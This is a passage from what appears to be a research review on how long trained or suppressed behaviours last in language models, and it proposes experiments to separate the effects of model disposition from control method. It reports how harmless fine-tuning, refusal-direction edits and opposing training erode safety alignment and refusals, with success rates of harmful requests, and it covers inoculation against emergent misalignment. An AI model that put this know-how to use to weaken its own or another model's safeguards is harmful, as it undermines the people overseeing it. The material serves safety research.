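Ji and colleagues represent later fine-tuning as a third dataset, much smaller than the pretraining data (D₁) and the alignment data (D₂). Adding it makes the model compress both earlier datasets less well, but compression of the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor of roughly |D₁|/|D₂|, where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the datasets and D₂ is the smaller. If there were 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a change that worsened compression of the pretraining data by 0.001 would worsen compression of the alignment data by about 1. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

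The proof assumes that answer probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers account for most of the total, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the theory's main limitation. The theory also leaves out the order of training. Suppose a certain opening has a probability of 0.9 in 1,000 alignment examples and 0.1 in 999,000 pretraining examples. The weighted average is 0.101, which would mean that alignment had barely changed the model. Real alignment training has a large effect, presumably because it comes last. Order also mattered in the impermanence experiment, where generic answers undid the alignment training only when they came after it.

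Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, resistance and rebound. For resistance, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each version on answers written by the others. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's answers in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different texts, so the loss may be lower because the earlier versions wrote answers that are easier to predict.

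The rebound experiments first trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the initial training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Scores dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results show how a behaviour gives way to opposing training, which may differ from what happens when the original training merely ends.

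Elasticity supports the argument from disposition less than it seems to. If the pull towards the default is proportional to the distance from it, as with a simple spring, an effect that starts at x₀ shrinks over time as

x(t) = x₀e^(−rt)

where r is the rate of return. By the time an effect of 10 points has fallen to 5, an effect of 60 points has fallen to 30. The nearby behaviour has lost fewer points, but retention is 0.5 for both. A pull of this kind also cannot explain why the models with more positive training ended lower than the others. It would bring the models closer together without making them change places.

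Elasticity also takes the pretrained model as its default, rather than the model just before fine-tuning. Most chat models are strongly disposed to refuse dangerous requests just before a customer fine-tunes them, so the argument from disposition predicts that refusals will last. Pretraining alone does little to produce refusals, so elasticity predicts that they will be among the first behaviours lost. A model can also lose most of an existing trait when a new control is used in training and then removed. This happened when researchers trained a model that had an evil disposition with an evil vector and then removed the vector.

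Later work has both used and complicated the idea of elasticity. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on sets of 3,000 harmless examples. They chose examples with large gradients, which call for the largest changes to the weights, examples with moderate gradients, or a random sample. Before this training, attempts to get harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 2.1% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded 18.4% of the time with the large-gradient examples, 12.7% with the random sample and 5.8% with the moderate-gradient examples.

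The examples with large gradients also left the model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the aligned one, as elasticity would suggest. But all three sets were the same size, so a law based only on the amounts of data cannot explain why their effects differed. Bach and colleagues found that the damaging examples tended to be tasks with very short answers, unlike the long ones the aligned model usually writes. They also checked whether the large gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights. They found a modest signal, only in the last layer and in different parts of it in the two models they examined, and they call this evidence preliminary. The effect here seems to depend on how far the new data are from the model's usual behaviour, a factor missing from the argument from disposition.

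### Models pretrained on aligned data

A more direct test is to give models different dispositions and then apply the same control method to all of them. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, comes close to this. It studies three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two pretrained on data selected to favour aligned behaviour and one on unfiltered data. The researchers fine-tuned each model to induce emergent misalignment and tested inoculation prompts of three strengths.

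Strong inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in all three models. At every strength, inoculation's effect on the models with aligned pretraining was within 3 percentage points of its effect on the unfiltered model. The researchers established this with an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin and so gives stronger evidence of similarity than failing to find a difference.

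The method evidently neither needs aligned pretraining nor is hindered by it. This is consistent with the model's prior disposition and the method having separate effects that add up. Instructions that elicited the trait also protected better than placebo instructions, and some protection remained when the instruction was present at test time, so the models had not merely tied the trait to the instruction. The low rates do not show that the trait was gone, since Dubiński and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues found that cues can bring it back in inoculated models.

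The experiment is a weak test of whether disposition affects persistence. A margin of 3 points is wide when the whole effect is about 7, so inoculation could have been much more effective in one model than in another and the difference would still have fallen within the margin. Strong inoculation also brought every model close to zero, which made differences between them hard to detect.

The larger difficulty is that, without inoculation, the models' rates of misalignment differed by only 0.7 points, so the method had almost the same amount to suppress in each. This is weak evidence against explaining persistence by disposition, because pretraining on aligned data did not noticeably protect a model from the harmful fine-tuning. But it may equally mean that the selected data barely changed the relevant disposition, in which case the three models started out much the same.

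## Experiments that could separate the two explanations

To separate the effects of disposition and method, researchers could look for models whose dispositions differ more than those of the three in the workshop experiment, or compare control methods directly. Neither approach is enough by itself, because models differ in much more than disposition, and a method has more effect when researchers apply more of it.

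### Why simple comparisons mislead

A simple test of disposition is to check whether the models most inclined towards a behaviour keep it longest. The refusal experiment by Glass and colleagues allows this. Their edit suppressed refusal, so the target behaviour was complying with harmful requests. SOLAR was by far the most disposed to comply, refusing only 60% of these requests before the edit. The table gives refusal rates before and after supervised training. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares each edited model with an unedited one that had the same training.

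| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then trained | Unedited, then trained | Retention | Retention against the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.79 | −0.04 | 0.30 |

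SOLAR, the model with the strongest disposition to comply, kept none of the edit's effect by the ordinary measure. But the same training also made the unedited SOLAR refuse more, so part of the change was unrelated to the edit. After correction for this, SOLAR's retention is 0.30, and Qwen3-14B's is the lowest.

Even the corrected figures can't settle the matter, because one unusual model can determine a correlation across only five. The edits also differed. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction completely from the Llama models but only weakened it, by a different amount in each layer, in Qwen and SOLAR, the two models that retained least. In the brevity experiment, all five models had the same kind of edit and Qwen and SOLAR again retained least, which suggests that the models themselves matter. But the models differ in size, architecture and training data as well as disposition.

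Measurement error can create a correlation between disposition and retention, even across many models. Suppose a model truly scores 20 before control, 80 under control and 50 afterwards, so that retention is 0.5. If researchers misread the baseline as 26, retention comes out as 24/54, or 0.44, and if they misread it as 14, retention comes out as 36/66, or 0.55. Models with overestimated baselines will seem to retain less. To avoid this, researchers can measure the baseline on two separate sets of answers, using one to calculate retention and the other to measure disposition.

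Comparing methods at unequal strength is no better. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, the steering vector protected the model less well than, as well as, or much better than a bank of three instructions, depending on the strength they chose.

### A crossed design

A crossed design applies every control method to every behaviour in every model, so researchers can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the behaviour. The following version would be large enough to test both explanations.

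1. Score many candidate behaviours in three models without any control, and measure how steerable each one is at low strengths. Choose twelve, three for each combination of high or low disposition and high or low steerability. Include some that are common in one model and rare in another, so that disposition varies while the behaviour stays the same.
2. Use four control methods: an instruction present during fine-tuning, a vector present during fine-tuning, an instruction used only to write the training answers, and a vector used only to write them.
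3. Add two no-control arms, where an arm is one version of the procedure. For the controls present during training, fine-tune a model on the same answers without the control. For the controls that write the answers, fine-tune a model on answers that it wrote without control.
4. Give every arm the same questions, the same number and length of answers, and the same training settings.
5. Set the strength of each control so that it raises the original model's trait score by the same amount, say 30 points, before withdrawal.
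6. Repeat every arm with five random seeds, and test the models after removing the control.

The design needs 3 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 1,080 training runs. Grant and colleagues report that one of their runs, on 4,681 examples with a 7-billion-parameter model, took about 15 minutes on a single H100 processor. At that speed, the training would take about 270 processor-hours, plus the time to write and grade the answers. Larger models would take longer.

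Researchers can compare steerability between behaviours only if they compute all the vectors in the same way. Bas and Novak found, for example, that vectors made from more examples kept working at higher strengths. A behaviour with 200 examples could therefore seem more steerable than one with 20 only because its vector was made from more examples.

Matching the strengths will be the hardest step. Some controls will not reach 30 points, and others will reach it only by making the answers less coherent. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers written under an instruction. Researchers therefore need to set a minimum coherence score, and should report every pair of model and behaviour they have to leave out.

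Grant and colleagues instead matched their methods by how much harmless learning each one blocked. They could not apply this rule in four of the nine further settings. In two, the instructions blocked the harmless habit regardless of how many were in the bank, and in the other two, the unprotected model hardly learned the habit. Even where the rule applied, the match could be loose. In the hallucination experiment, the models wrote 40.5% of their letters as capitals with the instructions and 64.9% with the vector. A crossed study could match the controls on their intended effect and also report how much harmless learning each one blocked.

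Researchers should also write down their predictions before training starts, because so many comparisons will produce some striking results by chance. Gupta and colleagues recorded theirs in an append-only file and reported the ones that failed, including a prediction that every method would at least halve the influence of misleading hints in Gemma-2-2B.

### The statistical model

The outcome for each run is retention corrected for what training does without the control:

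R = (score after withdrawal − score of the no-control arm) / effect of the control on the original model

R is negative when a control leaves less of the trait than training without it. Retention can then be broken into parts:

R = average + A(model, behaviour) + M(method) + I(model, behaviour, method) + error

A is the amount that a particular behaviour in a particular model adds under every method, and M is the amount that a method adds for every behaviour. I, the interaction, is the remainder, which arises because a method works differently for different behaviours or models.

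If A varies widely while M and I stay near zero, the same behaviours persist whatever the method. This is necessary for the explanation from disposition and steerability, but not sufficient, since behaviours differ in other ways. The researchers also have to fit

A = p × disposition + q × steerability + remainder

and find that the first two terms account for most of A. If the remainder is large, something else about the behaviours makes them last.

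A large M with little variation in A or I supports the explanation based on the control method. A large I means neither explanation is sufficient alone, because what a method leaves behind depends on the behaviour.

Consider a hypothetical experiment on two behaviours, flattery and deceit. A model generates the training answers while guided by either an instruction or a steering vector. The table shows how much of each behaviour would be retained in two possible scenarios.

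| Behaviour | Additive: instruction | Additive: vector | Interacting: instruction | Interacting: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Deceit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the additive case, retention is 0.3 higher for flattery than for deceit under either control, and 0.2 higher with the instruction than with the vector for either behaviour. The interaction is the gap between instruction and vector for flattery minus the same gap for deceit, (0.8 − 0.6) − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0. Both explanations hold, and each contributes a fixed amount.

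In the interacting world, the difference is (0.8 − 0.4) − (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.8. The method changes the retention of each behaviour by 0.4, but in opposite directions, so both methods average 0.55. A researcher who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that the method doesn't matter. One who tested only the instruction would find that flattery persists more than deceit, and one who tested only the vector would find the opposite.

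Some interactions appear only because of the scale used. If the instruction beat the vector by 0.3 for flattery and by 0.1 for deceit, stretching one end of the scale might make the gaps equal. A reversal like the one in the table is stronger evidence of an interaction, because it remains under any change of scale that keeps the scores in order.

The choice of methods can also decide the result in advance. Under the additive formulas, a control present during training lowers the final score and a control used to write the answers raises it, so a study that pooled all four methods would find a large M almost automatically. Fitting the model separately for each of these two uses is fairer, because M then compares an instruction with a vector used in the same way.

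The share of variation that each term explains has a similar weakness, because it depends on which behaviours and methods researchers choose. Behaviours with extreme dispositions make A look more important, and very similar methods make M look less important. Researchers should report how much retention changes for a given change in disposition, because that depends less on which behaviours they chose.

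### Changing disposition instead of observing it

A behaviour that is common by default usually has other factors favouring it, such as more supporting text in pretraining. To isolate the effect of disposition, researchers have to change only the disposition in copies of one model.

Changing the pretraining data would alter disposition most thoroughly, but it is expensive and may not work. The aligned pretraining experiment shows why researchers need to check that the models differ before applying any control. For rare traits, they should check the probabilities that the models assign to answers with and without the trait.

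Varying the prior fine-tuning takes less compute. Researchers can train one copy towards the trait, a second away from it, and a third on neutral answers for the same number of steps, to measure the effect of extra training by itself. They then apply the same control methods to every copy and give each its own no-control arms, because a disposition that came from fine-tuning may fade under any further training.

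Grant and colleagues did part of this when they fine-tuned models to be evil before applying their controls. Their results also suggest that a score alone may not fully describe a disposition. Two of the models had nearly the same evil score, one after 439 training steps and the other after 100. Single instructions later removed about twice as many points from the model trained for 100 steps as from the other, not counting the points that further unprotected training removed. The trait may have been less firmly established after the shorter training, although the two models also had different random seeds.

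A disposition installed by fine-tuning may behave differently from one the model already had, so the experiments should also include natural dispositions. One example is optimism, for which the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.7. After Grant and colleagues trained the model on optimistic answers, it scored 88.7 without protection, 78.5 with instructions and 67.5 with a vector. The vector lowered optimism below its natural level, much as it removed the evil trait that earlier fine-tuning had installed. However, optimism is only one trait, and it is among those for which the researchers could not match the two methods.

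Changing disposition may also change steerability, so researchers should remeasure both in every copy. In some cases they could change steerability alone. Glass and colleagues cite two kinds of training that make it hard to steer a model away from refusing while leaving the refusal direction in place. If a model trained this way still refuses as often as before, it has the same disposition as the original but is less steerable.

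Under the additive formulas, disposition should have no effect on corrected retention, because the model's starting score b cancels when the no-control arm is subtracted. Disposition can matter only if λ, the share of the gap that training closes, is larger for behaviours near the model's default. If retention is the same in all three copies, the explanation from disposition fails for that trait. If retention is highest in the copy trained towards the trait and lowest in the copy trained away from it, disposition has an effect of its own.

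### Opposite effects of steerability

The additive formulas also predict that steerability works in opposite directions, depending on when the control acts. Subtracting the no-control arm gives

control present during training: −λkc

control used only to write the answers: +λkc

Here c is the strength of the control and k is steerability, in points per unit of strength. If k rises while c stays the same, the first quantity falls and the second rises by the same amount. A more steerable trait should therefore be weaker after training with the control present, and stronger after training on answers written under that control.

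The main design would hide this effect because its matched strengths make kc equal for every behaviour. Testing for it requires extra runs that use the same strength for all behaviours and let the effect on the original model vary. Vectors suit these runs better than instructions because researchers can scale them all to the same length, as Zhang and colleagues did to make steering strengths comparable between behaviours.

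Suppose two traits each score 5 in the original model and 90 in the training answers, training closes 90% of the gap between those scores, and the vector has strength 2. For the controls that write the answers, the original model's own answers score 5.

| Trait | Effect on the original model | Vector present during training | Vector used only to write the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 81.5 | 5 |
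| Low steerability (k = 10) | 20 | 63.5 | 23 |
| High steerability (k = 30) | 60 | 27.5 | 59 |

The more steerable trait ends 36 points lower in one case and 36 points higher in the other. The formulas predict the size of the effect as well as its direction. The no-control arm gives λ = (81.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 0.9, so persistence should change by λc = 1.8 points for each extra point of steerability.

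The prediction fails if steerability affects persistence in the same direction in both cases. If steerable traits end higher both times, they are easier to make permanent, whereas if they end lower both times, traits that shift easily under control also shift back easily. A flat line would also count against the prediction if the vectors had clearly different effects on the original models and the estimate was precise enough to exclude the expected slope.

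If both predicted slopes appear, each explanation is partly right. In that case, how researchers use the control determines whether it leaves more or less of the trait, and steerability determines how much more or less.

Existing evidence addresses each half separately. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that brought out a trait most strongly tended to protect against it best, which fits the negative slope. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to work less well with a weak vector, which fits the positive slope, but they did not test vectors of different quality. The pirate vector in Qwen3-4B protected the model without first producing any pirate speech. This counts against the negative slope if steerability means a change in visible behaviour, but may not if it means a change in the probability of pirate speech.

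Researchers have to choose one measure of steerability before they see the results, or they could always find one that saves the prediction.

Researchers can also vary the potency of the vector while keeping the trait the same. If r is a random direction at right angles to the trait vector v, and has the same length, then

v′ = v cos θ + r sin θ

has that length too. At θ = 60°, v′ contains half as much of the trait direction as v does. Random vectors gave almost no protection against evil, so k should also fall by about half. This would test the formulas without comparing different behaviours. It would not show why one behaviour is naturally more steerable than another.

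### Arms that rule out other causes

Sham controls test whether any instruction or vector would have had the same effect. Grant and colleagues tried neutral instructions and random facts with several training procedures, and the models always learned at least 92% as much evil as they did without protection. But when the training answers were both evil and in capitals, a single instruction to use capitals, which never mentioned evil, reduced the evil that the model learned to 18% of the unprotected level.

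A study therefore needs one sham unrelated to the data and another that describes a different feature of the data. The training procedure also has to be the same. When Grant and colleagues copied Tan and colleagues' settings, the model learned 79% as much evil under the same instruction about capitals.

In every arm, researchers should test the model in a fresh conversation with no saved memories. Otherwise they could mistake an effect of earlier text, such as the switch to Chinese in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, for a lasting change in the model.

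Testing a model with varied prompts shows whether a trait is absent or only tied to the training context. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) covers three models, three narrow harmful datasets and five training variants. It tests each trained model with no system prompt and with the original inoculation instruction restored. Further tests use generic prompts, paraphrases of the instruction, and prompts that indirectly suggest a persona.

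Researchers can choose cues systematically instead of guessing. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models for synonyms of the invented quarantine token and collected the most frequent answers. The results of Kwon and colleagues suggest another method, which is to choose prompts whose activations vary widely in how similar they are to those from the training context.

The position of a cue can matter as much as its wording. Gupta and colleagues trained models to resist hints that came before a multiple-choice question. In Llama, activation-matching training removed 82% of hint-following when the hint came before the answer options but only 17% when it came after them, even though the hints compared had been about equally strong in the original model. A test that kept the hint in its training position would have greatly overstated how broadly the model had learned to resist hints.

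Each test should also score more than one behaviour. In models that Dubiński and colleagues inoculated against a Hitler persona, some prompts that did not bring back the persona still increased other misaligned answers. Training can remove useful behaviour along with the target. When Gupta and colleagues trained models to resist misleading hints, the models' response to correct hints fell by about as much as their response to misleading ones.

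Reapplying the control after withdrawal shows whether steerability has changed. The additive formulas hold only if it stays constant while the weights change. If a vector that added 30 points before training adds only 5 afterwards, the formulas don't hold, and a low trait score may mean that the vector's direction no longer affects the behaviour.

Any experiment that involves later training needs an untreated model for comparison. SOLAR's refusals show how much this comparison can change the result. If researchers have changed a model's disposition, the untreated model should be a copy with the changed disposition, not the original release.

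Internal measurements can show where a lasting change is located, but they can't replace tests of behaviour. Across the 20 runs by Glass and colleagues, recovery of the old behaviour had a correlation of only 0.23 with recovery of the old weights, and a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

Gupta and colleagues used a more direct method, copying the attention weights of a trained model into the original one block of layers at a time. When their training matched activations or attention patterns, copying either of two early blocks reproduced 49% to 73% of the trained models' resistance to hints. Copying the last block reproduced at most 8%. In a crossed study, the same procedure could show whether an instruction and a vector leave their effects in the same layers, even when the models behave alike.

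### What published studies have varied

The table compares the studies closest to the design. None of them crosses models, behaviours, control methods and dispositions.

| Study | What it varied | What it held fixed or matched | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Vector or instruction during training; strength; seven traits in one model; evil in four models; starting level of evil in one model | Training data and settings; strength, where the matching rule worked | Controls used only to write answers; all traits in all models; repeated seeds in some comparisons |
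| *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* | Pretraining data; strength of the instruction | Model size; the kind of harmful training | A second control method; clearly different dispositions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vector, instruction or reward alone; four kinds of behaviour | Mostly one starting model | Matched strength; changed disposition; a vector present during the weight updates |
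| Glass and colleagues | Five models; two behaviours; two kinds of later training | Later training settings across models | Other control methods; changed disposition; repeated seeds in most conditions |
| Gupta and colleagues | Four training methods; two models; type and place of the hint | Training questions; usually three seeds | Other behaviours; equal settings for all methods |
| *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* | Three models; three harmful datasets; five training variants | Tests with and without the training instruction | Vectors; changed disposition |
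| Bas and Novak | 50 behaviours; vector or instruction; strength | One main model; the grading method | Withdrawal of the control |
| Tallam | Self-description; memory | Model and tasks | An agent that gathered memories under the original description |

Grant and colleagues come nearest to separating the two explanations. They compared two methods at roughly matched strength and used sham controls, but they changed disposition for only one trait in one model, and both methods act during training. Zhang and colleagues studied controls that only shape the answers, but they used different behaviours and a different training algorithm, so comparing the two studies cannot test the opposite effects of steerability.

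The easiest next step would be to extend the work of Grant and colleagues. Their seven traits already have starting scores ranging from 0 for evil to 77.7 for optimism. Other researchers could use the same vectors to generate training answers for the same models, then fine-tune the models on those answers without the vectors.

### Sample size, graders and limits of the scale

An interaction takes more runs to detect than a simple difference, because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size d at the usual 5% level, the number of runs in each cell is about

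n = 31.4 × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of retention between runs that differ only in their random seed. If σ is 0.1 and d is 0.2, each cell needs eight runs. A difference of 0.2 between two cells needs only four. The five seeds in the proposed design would be too few for one pair of behaviours, but the design can pool its results over twelve.

Nobody knows σ well. The figure of about 0.013 from Glass and colleagues would make a single run almost sufficient, but it comes from five repeats with refusal rates between 0.13 and 0.16, where there was little room to vary. Runs that end in the middle of the scale may vary much more, so researchers should repeat several of those in a pilot before choosing the number of seeds.

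Collecting more answers from the same model does not show how much retention would vary if the model were trained again. In the SOLAR refusal run, retention was −0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.10. That interval accounts for the researchers' choice of 100 prompts but not for variation between training runs.

Researchers with a limited budget should add behaviours before seeds, because more seeds cannot make up for too few behaviours. The effect of steerability is a trend across model-behaviour pairs, and detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 independent pairs. Twelve behaviours in three models give 36 pairs, but these are not fully independent, because behaviours that are easier to steer in one model tend to be easier to steer in the others.

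Errors by the grading model matter more for measuring retention than for ranking arms. Grant and colleagues had a second language model regrade 192,000 answers. Of 5,005 significant differences between arms, 4,984 kept the same direction and none significantly reversed. However, the second model's scores were usually a few points higher, and in arms with intermediate scores they differed from the first model's by up to 31.9 points.

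Retention stays the same if two graders' scores differ by a constant amount, but not if they differ most in the middle of the scale. Suppose one grader gives scores of 0, 90 and 45 before, during and after control, and another gives 0, 92 and 70. Both rank the three stages in the same order, but retention is 0.50 for the first grader and 0.76 for the second. This kind of difference could also produce an apparent interaction.

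People should therefore grade a sample of answers from every arm, particularly those with mid-scale scores, without knowing which arm each answer came from. McKenzie and colleagues ran such a check on a broader grader for their steering experiments. Among the answers the grader scored highest, its average score was 8.2 and the human average was 3.3, so they did not use the grader for their results.

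Scoring without a grader can fail too. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multiple-choice answer disagreed with the full written answer on up to a fifth of prompts. One of their treated models chose D for 54% of questions without hints, which made it look resistant to any hint that named another letter. How a model is stored can also affect its results. Merging adapters into weights saved at low numerical precision changed the results of 48 of 51 models by more than a limit the team had set in advance.

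Finally, scores at the bottom of the scale can hide the differences the experiment is meant to find. Grant and colleagues' vector and instructions both reduced learned pirate speech from 87.9 to 0.0 and the use of capitals from 97.8 to 0.0, so one method could have been much stronger than the other without the scores showing it. A pilot study should find strengths that leave most scores between about 20 and 80. Where that is impossible, researchers can compare the probabilities the model assigns to answers with and without the trait.
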